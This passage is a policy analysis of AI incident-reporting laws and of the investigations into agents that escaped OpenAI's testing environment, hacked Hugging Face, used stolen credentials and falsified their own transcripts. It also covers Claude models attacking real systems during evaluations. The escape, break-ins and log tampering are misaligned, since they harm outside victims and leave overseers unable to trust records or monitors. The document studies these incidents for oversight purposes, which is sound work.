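New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have required them to report a model acting without a user's request if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul moved the act closer to California's approach but kept a shorter deadline than California's.

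The European Union sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to comply. The code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, which could cover an attack by an agent even if no one was hurt. It is less clear how the code applies to a research model that the company never intends to sell in Europe.

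| Rule | Legal status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | A critical safety incident: in most categories death, injury or catastrophic damage; otherwise deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
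| California, November recommendations | Not law | A wider range of safety incidents | 48 hours for critical safety incidents | State government |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | A critical safety incident, in terms modelled on California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

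A company that operates in all three places could owe several reports on one event, each with its own deadline and legal test. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then comply with that instead, but violates California law if it chooses this option and fails to meet the federal standard. The provision would become useful if Congress passed a reporting requirement such as the one in the FRONTIER Act without overriding California's law altogether.

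### Choosing a trigger and a deadline

A broad reporting trigger could overwhelm officials with trivial reports, though the published figures suggest that this depends on which actions it covers. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September. If developers had to report whenever a model accessed an outsider's system without permission, a state office might receive perhaps a few hundred reports a year, which a small team could read. If they had to report every action outside the limits of a test, there could be many thousands of reports, most of them describing an agent that tried a blocked connection and gave up.

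A narrow trigger saves that work, but officials then learn about a problem only when it has become a disaster. By late May, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face credentials. These events were the most useful warning available before July, but a rule based on harm would not have required a report, because no one was injured and the damage was small. A trigger based on what the model did (it entered someone else's system, or it defeated the developer's monitoring) therefore seems better suited to evaluation incidents than one based on the resulting damage. Developers could report less serious events in batches, perhaps quarterly, with the risk summaries they already send.

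A broad rule also has to specify what counts as one incident. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A company could count that as one incident, as hundreds of incidents by counting each run separately, or as several incidents grouped by victim. The choice affects the number of reports, the size of any penalty and comparisons between companies. Counting by victim and by period would probably work best, since the victims are the people who need to act on the information.

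Fast reporting creates a different problem, because early accounts are often wrong. OpenAI first said the July attack was an attempt to steal test solutions, but METR's investigation later produced a more convincing explanation. OpenAI was still finding affected accounts, and another version of the model involved, more than a week after it discovered the attack. A company required to explain the cause within 48 hours would be guessing, and might then feel bound to defend its guess.

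Officials can wait to learn the cause, but on the second day they need to know whether the agents are still active, whose systems they have entered and whether any stolen passwords still work. A developer can usually answer some of these questions quickly and say which ones it can't yet answer. SB 53's form requires so little information that 48 hours should be enough to complete it. Deciding whether the incident qualifies is harder, particularly when that depends on a judgement about catastrophic risk. If California shortened the deadline and kept the present definition, cautious companies might report everything, and others might say that they had not yet "discovered" a critical safety incident because they were still assessing the risk.

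The usual approach is to require a brief early notice and a fuller report later. The EU code asks for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and for a final report within 60 days of its resolution. In California the later report is optional, but the state could require it and still get early warnings. SB 53 already gives companies some protection if an early statement turns out to be wrong, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

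### When officials want more than a company has published

In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to ask for more details about the Hugging Face incident, warning of "an imminent risk of substantial harm". Such a letter puts public pressure on a company, but the company can decide what to send back. On August 24, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further and issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information. OpenAI published its technical report two days later.

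The report answered many questions about that one attack, but California also wanted information about others. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena later that month, according to his office's account in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of the company's models. OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to continuing to work with Bonta's office. Bonta also said in September that he was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

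With a subpoena, the attorney general can demand much more than an incident report, including internal messages, transcripts, security logs and lists of other incidents, whether or not those incidents meet SB 53's definition. But the recipient can object, black out passages or read the request narrowly, and the attorney general then has to negotiate or ask a court to enforce the demand, which can take months. An official who doesn't know about a particular incident can also only request records of incidents in general.

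Legislators have also questioned AI company executives and outside experts, at a California committee hearing in October (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Evaluators including METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Such testimony helps legislators write laws because it describes practice across the industry. But it is a poor way to reconstruct a particular incident, since witnesses answer from memory or prepared statements and few legislators have the time or training to check the answers against system logs.

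### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it tested them. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the testing environment in the weeks before the July attack, and that it broke its internal policies. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them.

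OpenAI's chronology of the June 27 alert supports the complaint's allegation that warnings were ignored. The complaint fits the published record less well where it states that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. That statement omits OpenAI's internal alert of July 19.

Much of the complaint alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's investigation and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. The state claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. The state also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly,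 and that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

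Both sides have a point about disclosure. OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack are unusually detailed, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from them. But the reports mainly concern one incident, and the state is asking about every incident. If more than 80 occurred, the attorney general could not judge from even an excellent report on the worst one whether the others had the same causes. Pusateri's statement does not directly address the claim that OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas were thin. A judge could settle that by comparing what the state requested with what the company handed over.

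The suit relies on two older and broader laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI's statements about safety and its agents' unauthorised access both count as such practices. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state contends that the potential damage from unsafe testing to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs its value to society.

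The state can use these laws without showing that anything met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. But neither law contains a standard for testing AI models, so the court would have to decide after the event what adequate containment looks like, with experts on each side. The nuisance claim may be particularly hard to win, because the known victims are identifiable organisations and much of the harm to the wider public that the state describes, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals, has not happened. Still, courts can order a dangerous activity to stop without waiting for the worst outcome, and the state can cite repeated incidents as evidence of the danger.

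The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, such as by the number of people who received a misleading statement. Even so, an order governing how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the fines.

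A lawsuit also gives the state stronger tools for obtaining evidence. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand documents and question OpenAI staff under oath, and a judge can penalise the company for withholding material. That could produce the fullest record yet of the incidents that OpenAI has not described publicly. But much of the evidence may remain under seal, and a settlement could end the case before it comes out. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

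## Carrying out an independent investigation

Someone has to work out what the agents did and why from the records that incident reports and subpoenas supply. OpenAI invited outsiders to do part of this work for the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

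The resulting report describes the inquiry's terms and limits in unusual detail. This makes it a good guide to the choices involved, including those made before any investigator arrives.

### Containing the agents and saving the evidence

The developer has to stop the agents first, and how it does so affects what investigators can learn. It can end the runs, which is quick but may wipe files and memory on the machines the agents were using. Or it can cut those machines off from the network and freeze them, which keeps more evidence but takes longer and depends on the isolation holding. If agents have broken out of one sandbox, ending the runs is usually safer, provided the developer keeps its logs elsewhere.

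By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held their main message board. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, so agents could have changed or deleted messages before then. METR thinks this is unlikely but could not rule it out. A continuous backup that the agents couldn't reach would have removed the doubt.

The developer also has to decide what to do with the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main research model and barred its own researchers from using it. This preserved the model and kept it from doing more harm, but also prevented METR's team from querying it. OpenAI could have kept a copy available for investigators. That would have been risky with a model that had just attacked another company, but much of the useful work doesn't require giving the model tools. Investigators can show it part of a saved transcript and record the action it proposes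 without carrying it out.

### Choosing the questions

On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating agents' propensities after an incident. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log cases where agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them closely.

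OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six of them closely resemble questions in METR's proposal, but the agreement left out nearly everything in the proposal about causes and remedies.

| Question in METR's proposal | Did the OpenAI inquiry cover it? |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | Yes, including the instructions they received |
| Which safeguards were active? | In part: METR noted that OpenAI had switched off its filters for hacking requests, but did not assess how well any safeguard worked |
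| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Yes |
| Did the agents try to conceal what they were doing? | Yes |
| Did different agents work together? | Yes |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | No |
| Did the incident belong to a broader pattern? | No |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | No |
| Would the developer's planned fixes address the causes? | No |

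OpenAI requested the seventh question, whether the ExploitGym exercise had itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. A company has an obvious interest in blaming the test instead of the model, but the question was fair. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think roughly 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

The agreement excluded all other questions, including how far the agents had compromised other systems and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. OpenAI also set the dates, from June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the package service that day, and July 13 because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. METR had no mandate to check the reason for the start date, and almost all the transcripts it read came from July 7 or later.

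A narrow scope has advantages, since three people could not have examined every agent OpenAI had run since May, and answers that arrived in 2027 would have been less useful to other companies. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts. But the dates chosen for this investigation excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems in mid-July, and its questions did not cover the staff's decision to let the June run continue. Readers will learn a great deal from METR's report about how the agents behaved, but to find out whether OpenAI should have stopped them, they will have to rely on the company's own account or on the California lawsuit.

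It would have been better to limit the questions and leave the dates open, so that investigators could follow a lead back to May if it helped answer one of the questions.

### Agreeing on access and publication

METR's July proposal would let investigators run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use AI models to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR would add ablation tests, in which the developer trains a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

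At OpenAI, the team received transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought and a copy of the message board, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It had to request data from OpenAI because it could not retrieve it from the company's systems itself. This arrangement protects customers' data and unrelated secrets, and OpenAI had good reason to be careful about creating new accounts just after its agents had been stealing passwords. But investigators can only request records they have some reason to think exist. With direct access, they might find something that neither they nor the company had thought to look for.

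The team also needed a lot of computing power, because a typical transcript was far too long for a person to read. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the team could process from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. It also turned off the filters that blocked analysis of hacking. METR's team used GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Using an open model on OpenAI's machines would have avoided relying on a model involved in the attack, but the analysis might have been somewhat worse.

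Before work begins, the two sides also have to settle who controls the report. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could give a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public.

These terms have varied across Anthropic's agreements with METR. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. An unused veto can still affect a report because the reviewers know about it while they write.

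In October, Anthropic gave up the veto for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive "employee-like access" and publish its own risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and office space. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Groups on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need permission to publish.

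METR used a similar right in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This right does very little harm to a company with legitimate secrets, and without it a reader can't tell a complete report from a heavily edited one. Still, according to CNA, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak.

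For the inquiry into its own evaluation incidents, Anthropic agreed in September to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. (METR's November study of how Anthropic uses AI in its research is a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.)

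### Collecting the data and reconstructing events

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the team about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. The team asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full copy of the board. In its first draft, the team said it could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to respond to an emergency, but it tends to miss whatever the responders don't yet know about. To find out how much was missing, METR's team took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample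 and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

METR had already proposed a broader set of data on August 3, but offered to continue with what it had if speed mattered more. OpenAI chose speed at first, then collected the larger set after the team's second draft described the gap. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board during the incident. The extra data changed the findings by showing that some agents had succeeded in tampering with their own transcripts, which the team had not known before.

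Anthropic's July search for incidents missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR's outside review, which had not yet started. One of the transcripts contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It dated from January, three months earlier than any incident Anthropic had known about. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found no other incident as severe.

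Once investigators have the records, they need to put them in order. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR's team looked for moments when an agent had checked a clock or received a dated reply from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between. It tested this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The team also matched messages to the agents that had written and read them, so it could follow a plan from one agent to the next.

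To find particular kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive or warn people, the team had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript and flag examples. The team ran twelve of these sweeps but did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of them, including two on how the agents had organised themselves. A longer visit would have cost little compared with the computing.

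### Testing explanations

A good chronology can fit more than one explanation. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that the real internet was a simulation. In September, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had also been reckless. It said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

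Anthropic changed its mind partly because of resampling experiments, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence, and see whether it acts differently. If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, stronger signs that they were real should have stopped it. Those signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that no one had authorised the attack.

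The experiments also cast doubt on the most encouraging result from July. Anthropic's internal research model had stopped when it realised its target was real, but in most of the reruns it kept attacking. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky, which nobody could have learned from the transcript alone.

Rerunning a test with several models from the same point can help separate the model's effect from the test's. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real GitHub project. The institute and Anthropic each analysed the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's reruns from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. All four models faced a similar situation,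 so a badly designed test can't be the whole explanation.

METR could not run experiments like these on OpenAI's main research model. It inferred the agents' motive from their messages and chains of thought. Anthropic relied on the same kind of evidence in July and had to revise its conclusion within six weeks, so METR's account should count as the best available explanation until someone tests it on the model itself.

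Finding the cause in training is harder still. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, despite having full access to its own models and training data. Even if OpenAI had allowed METR's team to ask about training, the team probably would not have found an answer in six days.

### Reviewing the draft and publishing

METR sent OpenAI six versions of its report between August 1 and August 21, and OpenAI returned comments or redactions four times. METR did much of this rewriting because it had new data, but it also made some edits in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to 30, so the public version paraphrases some of the more than 100 quotations in the private version. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR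 says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and its team worried that a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that these concerns affected some of its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, and readers cannot tell which sentences it softened.

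A company needs to see a draft of the report so it can correct mistakes and spot any passwords or unfixed security weaknesses in it. It doesn't need to comment on emphasis and tone, so an agreement could limit its comments to factual errors and specified secrets, and let it publish any other objections in a reply. But some companies would refuse to invite investigators on those terms, at least while inviting them remains voluntary.

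METR and OpenAI both published their reports on August 26. OpenAI used METR's findings in its report, but METR did not see that report beforehand and had no mandate to verify it. METR's involvement is therefore no reason to trust OpenAI's statements about matters METR did not investigate, such as how quickly OpenAI's staff responded.

Another choice is how much evidence to publish. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity a month after the inquiry, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for much of the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, so it is hard for others to assess an expert's verdict without seeing the evidence. If this is right, investigators should publish as much of the evidence as they safely can. Anthropic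 has released the full Mythos 5 transcript from its most serious incident, so other researchers can challenge its interpretation. This is much harder for the Hugging Face attack because of OpenAI's limit of 30 quotations.

### What other investigators could see

Hugging Face investigated the same attack from the victim's side. It could establish from its server logs which systems the agents had entered and what they had taken, but not why they had done it.

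OpenAI's internal team had the widest access. It could examine the agents, the company's infrastructure and the staff's decisions, from the first signs in May to the final shutdown of the model. But it was also assessing its own colleagues and employer.

After a network break-in, companies often hire a specialist security firm such as CrowdStrike. These firms have well-tested methods for working out how an intruder got in, what it reached and whether it is still there. But a conventional forensic investigation isn't designed to explain why an AI model attacked. Researchers at organizations like METR can study that question, though they shouldn't be the only people checking whether the network is secure again.

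### Accident investigators with legal powers

All these inquiries depended on what the companies were willing to do. Airlines don't have that control over accident investigations in the US. Federal law (chapter 11 of title 49 of the US Code) directs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, to investigate civil aircraft accidents. Its investigators can enter the property where an accident happened, inspect related records and facilities, and subpoena witnesses and evidence. The NTSB has no authority over AI incidents outside transport.

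The NTSB still relies on the companies involved for expertise. Under its party system, it can invite an airline or a manufacturer to contribute technical staff, who work under the direction of the board's investigator. Its investigation rules exclude lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Companies can propose findings, but the board decides the probable cause and publishes the report. At OpenAI, the roles were roughly reversed, with the outsiders contributing the expertise and the company deciding which questions to allow and what to redact.

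Two other features of the law would be worth copying. Nobody can use the board's report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute its wording. The law also prohibits the board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. A similar rule for chains of thought could protect a developer's secrets while letting the investigator choose what to quote.

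The board's weakness is that its final report on a major accident usually takes a year or more, though it often issues a preliminary report within about a month. A finding that arrives after 18 months is still useful in aviation because an aircraft design may stay in service for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

An invited inquiry can move much faster. METR's team started work at OpenAI the evening the two sides reached an agreement, and published four weeks later. The team found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, and OpenAI eventually supplied far more data than it had at first. By contrast, staff who expect a subpoena tend to consult a lawyer before answering questions, and the lawyer may advise them to say as little as possible.

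The strongest argument for compulsory investigation is that a company can't invite anyone to investigate an incident it hasn't disclosed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI disclosed this only after Reuters made it public. A body with legal powers could open an inquiry when a victim complains, and could set the questions and dates itself. It also wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

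Permanent access is a possible compromise. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to placing government examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Investigators who already have laptops and know the staff could start work within hours of an incident. But bank examiners work for a regulator and have legal authority, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines.

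Lawmakers could combine the two kinds of inquiry by letting a developer invite researchers immediately and requiring it to preserve the model, logs and transcripts for an official body that might investigate later. That body would need people who can analyse thousands of very long transcripts, and the computing power to do it. METR's team relied on free credits from OpenAI for its computing, which a public investigator probably shouldn't do.

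## Judging what a published incident report establishes

Most people who rely on an incident report, including legislators, auditors and judges, will never see the transcripts behind it. They can still judge how far to trust it by asking who chose the data, what the investigators excluded, what the company redacted, whether the records are intact, who analysed them and whether anyone else could check the result. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is a good example because METR answers most of these questions in it, often with numbers.

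METR describes the limitations of its account at length, while the contents page of OpenAI's technical report lists no section on limitations. This difference doesn't make OpenAI's account more reliable.

### Who chose the data

OpenAI chose the transcripts that METR analysed. It found the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. The later set of 1,196 came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board; 1,074 were from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

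Searching for signs of intrusion is a good way to learn how an attack worked, but it can't show how common a behaviour was, because it mostly selects transcripts from agents involved in the attack. The later search followed a rule that outsiders can understand and that OpenAI could not easily have adjusted to leave out embarrassing cases. However, it would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board.

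Checking which transcripts support each claim also helps. METR used only 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn at random from the older set, to test whether agents knew that the attack was out of bounds. The quotations leave little doubt that some agents knew, but the sample is too small to establish what share did. Even if all 10 agents in a random sample had known, the true share in the older set could have been as low as 74%.

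### How much of the activity the data covered

To test its final set, METR took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each one. The agent identified the likely author of 99 messages. For 93 of those, it also found the exact action that had posted the message.

METR concludes that the agents in its data were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can only just support this. Suppose the true share of traceable messages is p. The chance of tracing all 100 would then be p^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.97. So even a perfect result would have left open the possibility that 3% of the messages came from agents outside the data. With one failure, the relevant chance is that of tracing at least 99 messages:

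p^100 + 100 × p^99 × (1 − p)

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.953. The best estimate of the true share is 99%. It is probably above 95%, but could be only slightly so.

The same reasoning gives a range for each tracing exercise. The table uses 95% intervals, which allow for error in both directions and so start a little lower than the one-sided figure of 95.3%. If investigators repeated the sampling many times, at least 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

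| Transcripts tested | Who ran the check | Messages traced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of about 285 | METR | 3 of 15 about the attack | 4% to 48% |
| First set of about 285 | OpenAI | About 75 of 300 about the attack | 20% to 30% |
| Final set of about 1,300, author identified | METR | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.97% |
| Final set of about 1,300, exact action found | METR | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |

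METR's sample of 15 showed that the first set was missing much of the activity, but the set could have held anywhere from a twentieth to nearly half of it. OpenAI's larger sample narrowed this range considerably. OpenAI's search also missed some authors who were in the data, so the final estimate was roughly 30% rather than the 25% OpenAI had traced.

The 93 messages matter because many transcripts have gaps. METR believes it has "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board, and the sample is consistent with that figure, but also with 86%.

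METR's appendix contains a small mistake. The text lists six messages with an identified author but no located action, while the table's rows add up to seven, which makes 101 messages in total. Redwood Research's web version has the same rows. The mistake doesn't affect the figure of 99, because both the text and the table show only one message without an identified author. Readers can work this out only because METR published its counts as well as its conclusion.

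An interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for bias in where the sample came from. METR drew its messages from the same board that OpenAI had used to select the transcripts, so it could not have found agents that never posted there. The sample also left out the files that agents shared. Agents that posted often are overrepresented in a random sample of messages, so covering 99% of messages doesn't mean covering 99% of agents. A stronger check would try to match each action in Hugging Face's server logs to a transcript, because OpenAI had no part in creating those logs.

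### What the investigation left out

OpenAI set the dates for METR's inquiry and the two sides agreed on seven questions, so any finding that there was nothing more applies only to those dates and questions. In one search, METR looked for other organisations that agents had hacked on their way to Hugging Face. It found no major targets apart from OpenAI, but the team read the results quickly, and attacks unconnected with Hugging Face were outside the inquiry. METR's findings therefore don't establish that the agents attacked nobody else.

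OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Readers therefore learn that staff advised that the June run did not have to be stopped, but not why. A chart of how often agents probed systems outside their tasks covers only "some part of training" for one training run. OpenAI may have had a good reason for choosing that part, but without knowing it, readers can't tell whether the rise shown in the chart is typical.

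### Whether the records are intact

Some agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, so the transcripts are not completely accurate. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it noticed were small and obvious experiments. The true figure is probably higher, because skilful falsification would be harder to spot and METR's search missed several cases, including one involving the agent that started the message board. Claims supported by both several transcripts and the board's messages are therefore more reliable than claims that depend on one agent's transcript.

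OpenAI appears to contradict METR on this point. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", yet METR found falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which METR never saw succeed either. Neither report resolves the difference, which matters because OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack depend heavily on monitoring what its agents do.

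Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. When the machines running the agents reset, some recent activity disappeared from the transcripts. METR first estimated that this had removed 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the board, then lowered the figure to 3–4%.

The times in the report are estimates too. METR tested its method on about 139,000 actions whose real times it knew. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test also covered mostly easy cases, because known times tend to occur close together. The chronology should be reliable for the order of the main events, but it would be risky to use it to decide which of two agents had an idea first if their times are only minutes apart.

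### Who did the analysis

AI agents did most of the analysis, because a single transcript could run to many millions of tokens. METR's staff read many board messages and some transcript excerpts, but GPT-5.6 Sol usually chose the excerpts. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript work, half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". He also noted that the agents doing the analysis were about as capable as those they were studying.

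Some of the analysis agents' mistakes are known. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR's staff didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

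METR has no specific evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but it can't rule this out. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack.

These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. If GPT-5.6 Sol cites a message in which one agent assigns work to another, a person can read it to check. A finding that something didn't happen is much harder to confirm. METR's search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were genuine. We can tell from this how often the search raised false alarms, but not how many genuine cases it missed. METR's finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from people has the same problem. An early search for deception had missed the falsified transcript entries.

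Investigators could estimate how often the model misses cases by planting known examples in the transcripts and counting how many it finds. If it found all 50 planted examples, it would probably miss fewer than 6% of similar ones. The miss rate for real cases could be higher, because they may be subtler than the planted ones.

OpenAI used similar methods to search the records of millions of runs for misbehaviour, which people could not have done by hand. Its claim that cheating increased during training is therefore only as reliable as its method of detecting cheating, and the report does not give that method's error rate.

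### What OpenAI withheld

METR marks where it had to paraphrase an agent's reasoning, and usually says when OpenAI removed something and why. Most of the removals were for intellectual property reasons. They include part of one agent's name and details of how often machines reset. METR warns that it may have rounded some figures about resets "in some way that we are intentionally not describing". It doesn't think these details matter to its conclusions, which is reassuring, but readers can't check this for themselves.

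A redaction is most damaging when it hides the reasons for a conclusion. OpenAI's redactions include METR's explanation for lowering its estimate of lost activity from 7.5% to 3–4%, so nobody outside can judge whether the change was justified. The omission matters little here because the message-tracing exercise gave a similar result.

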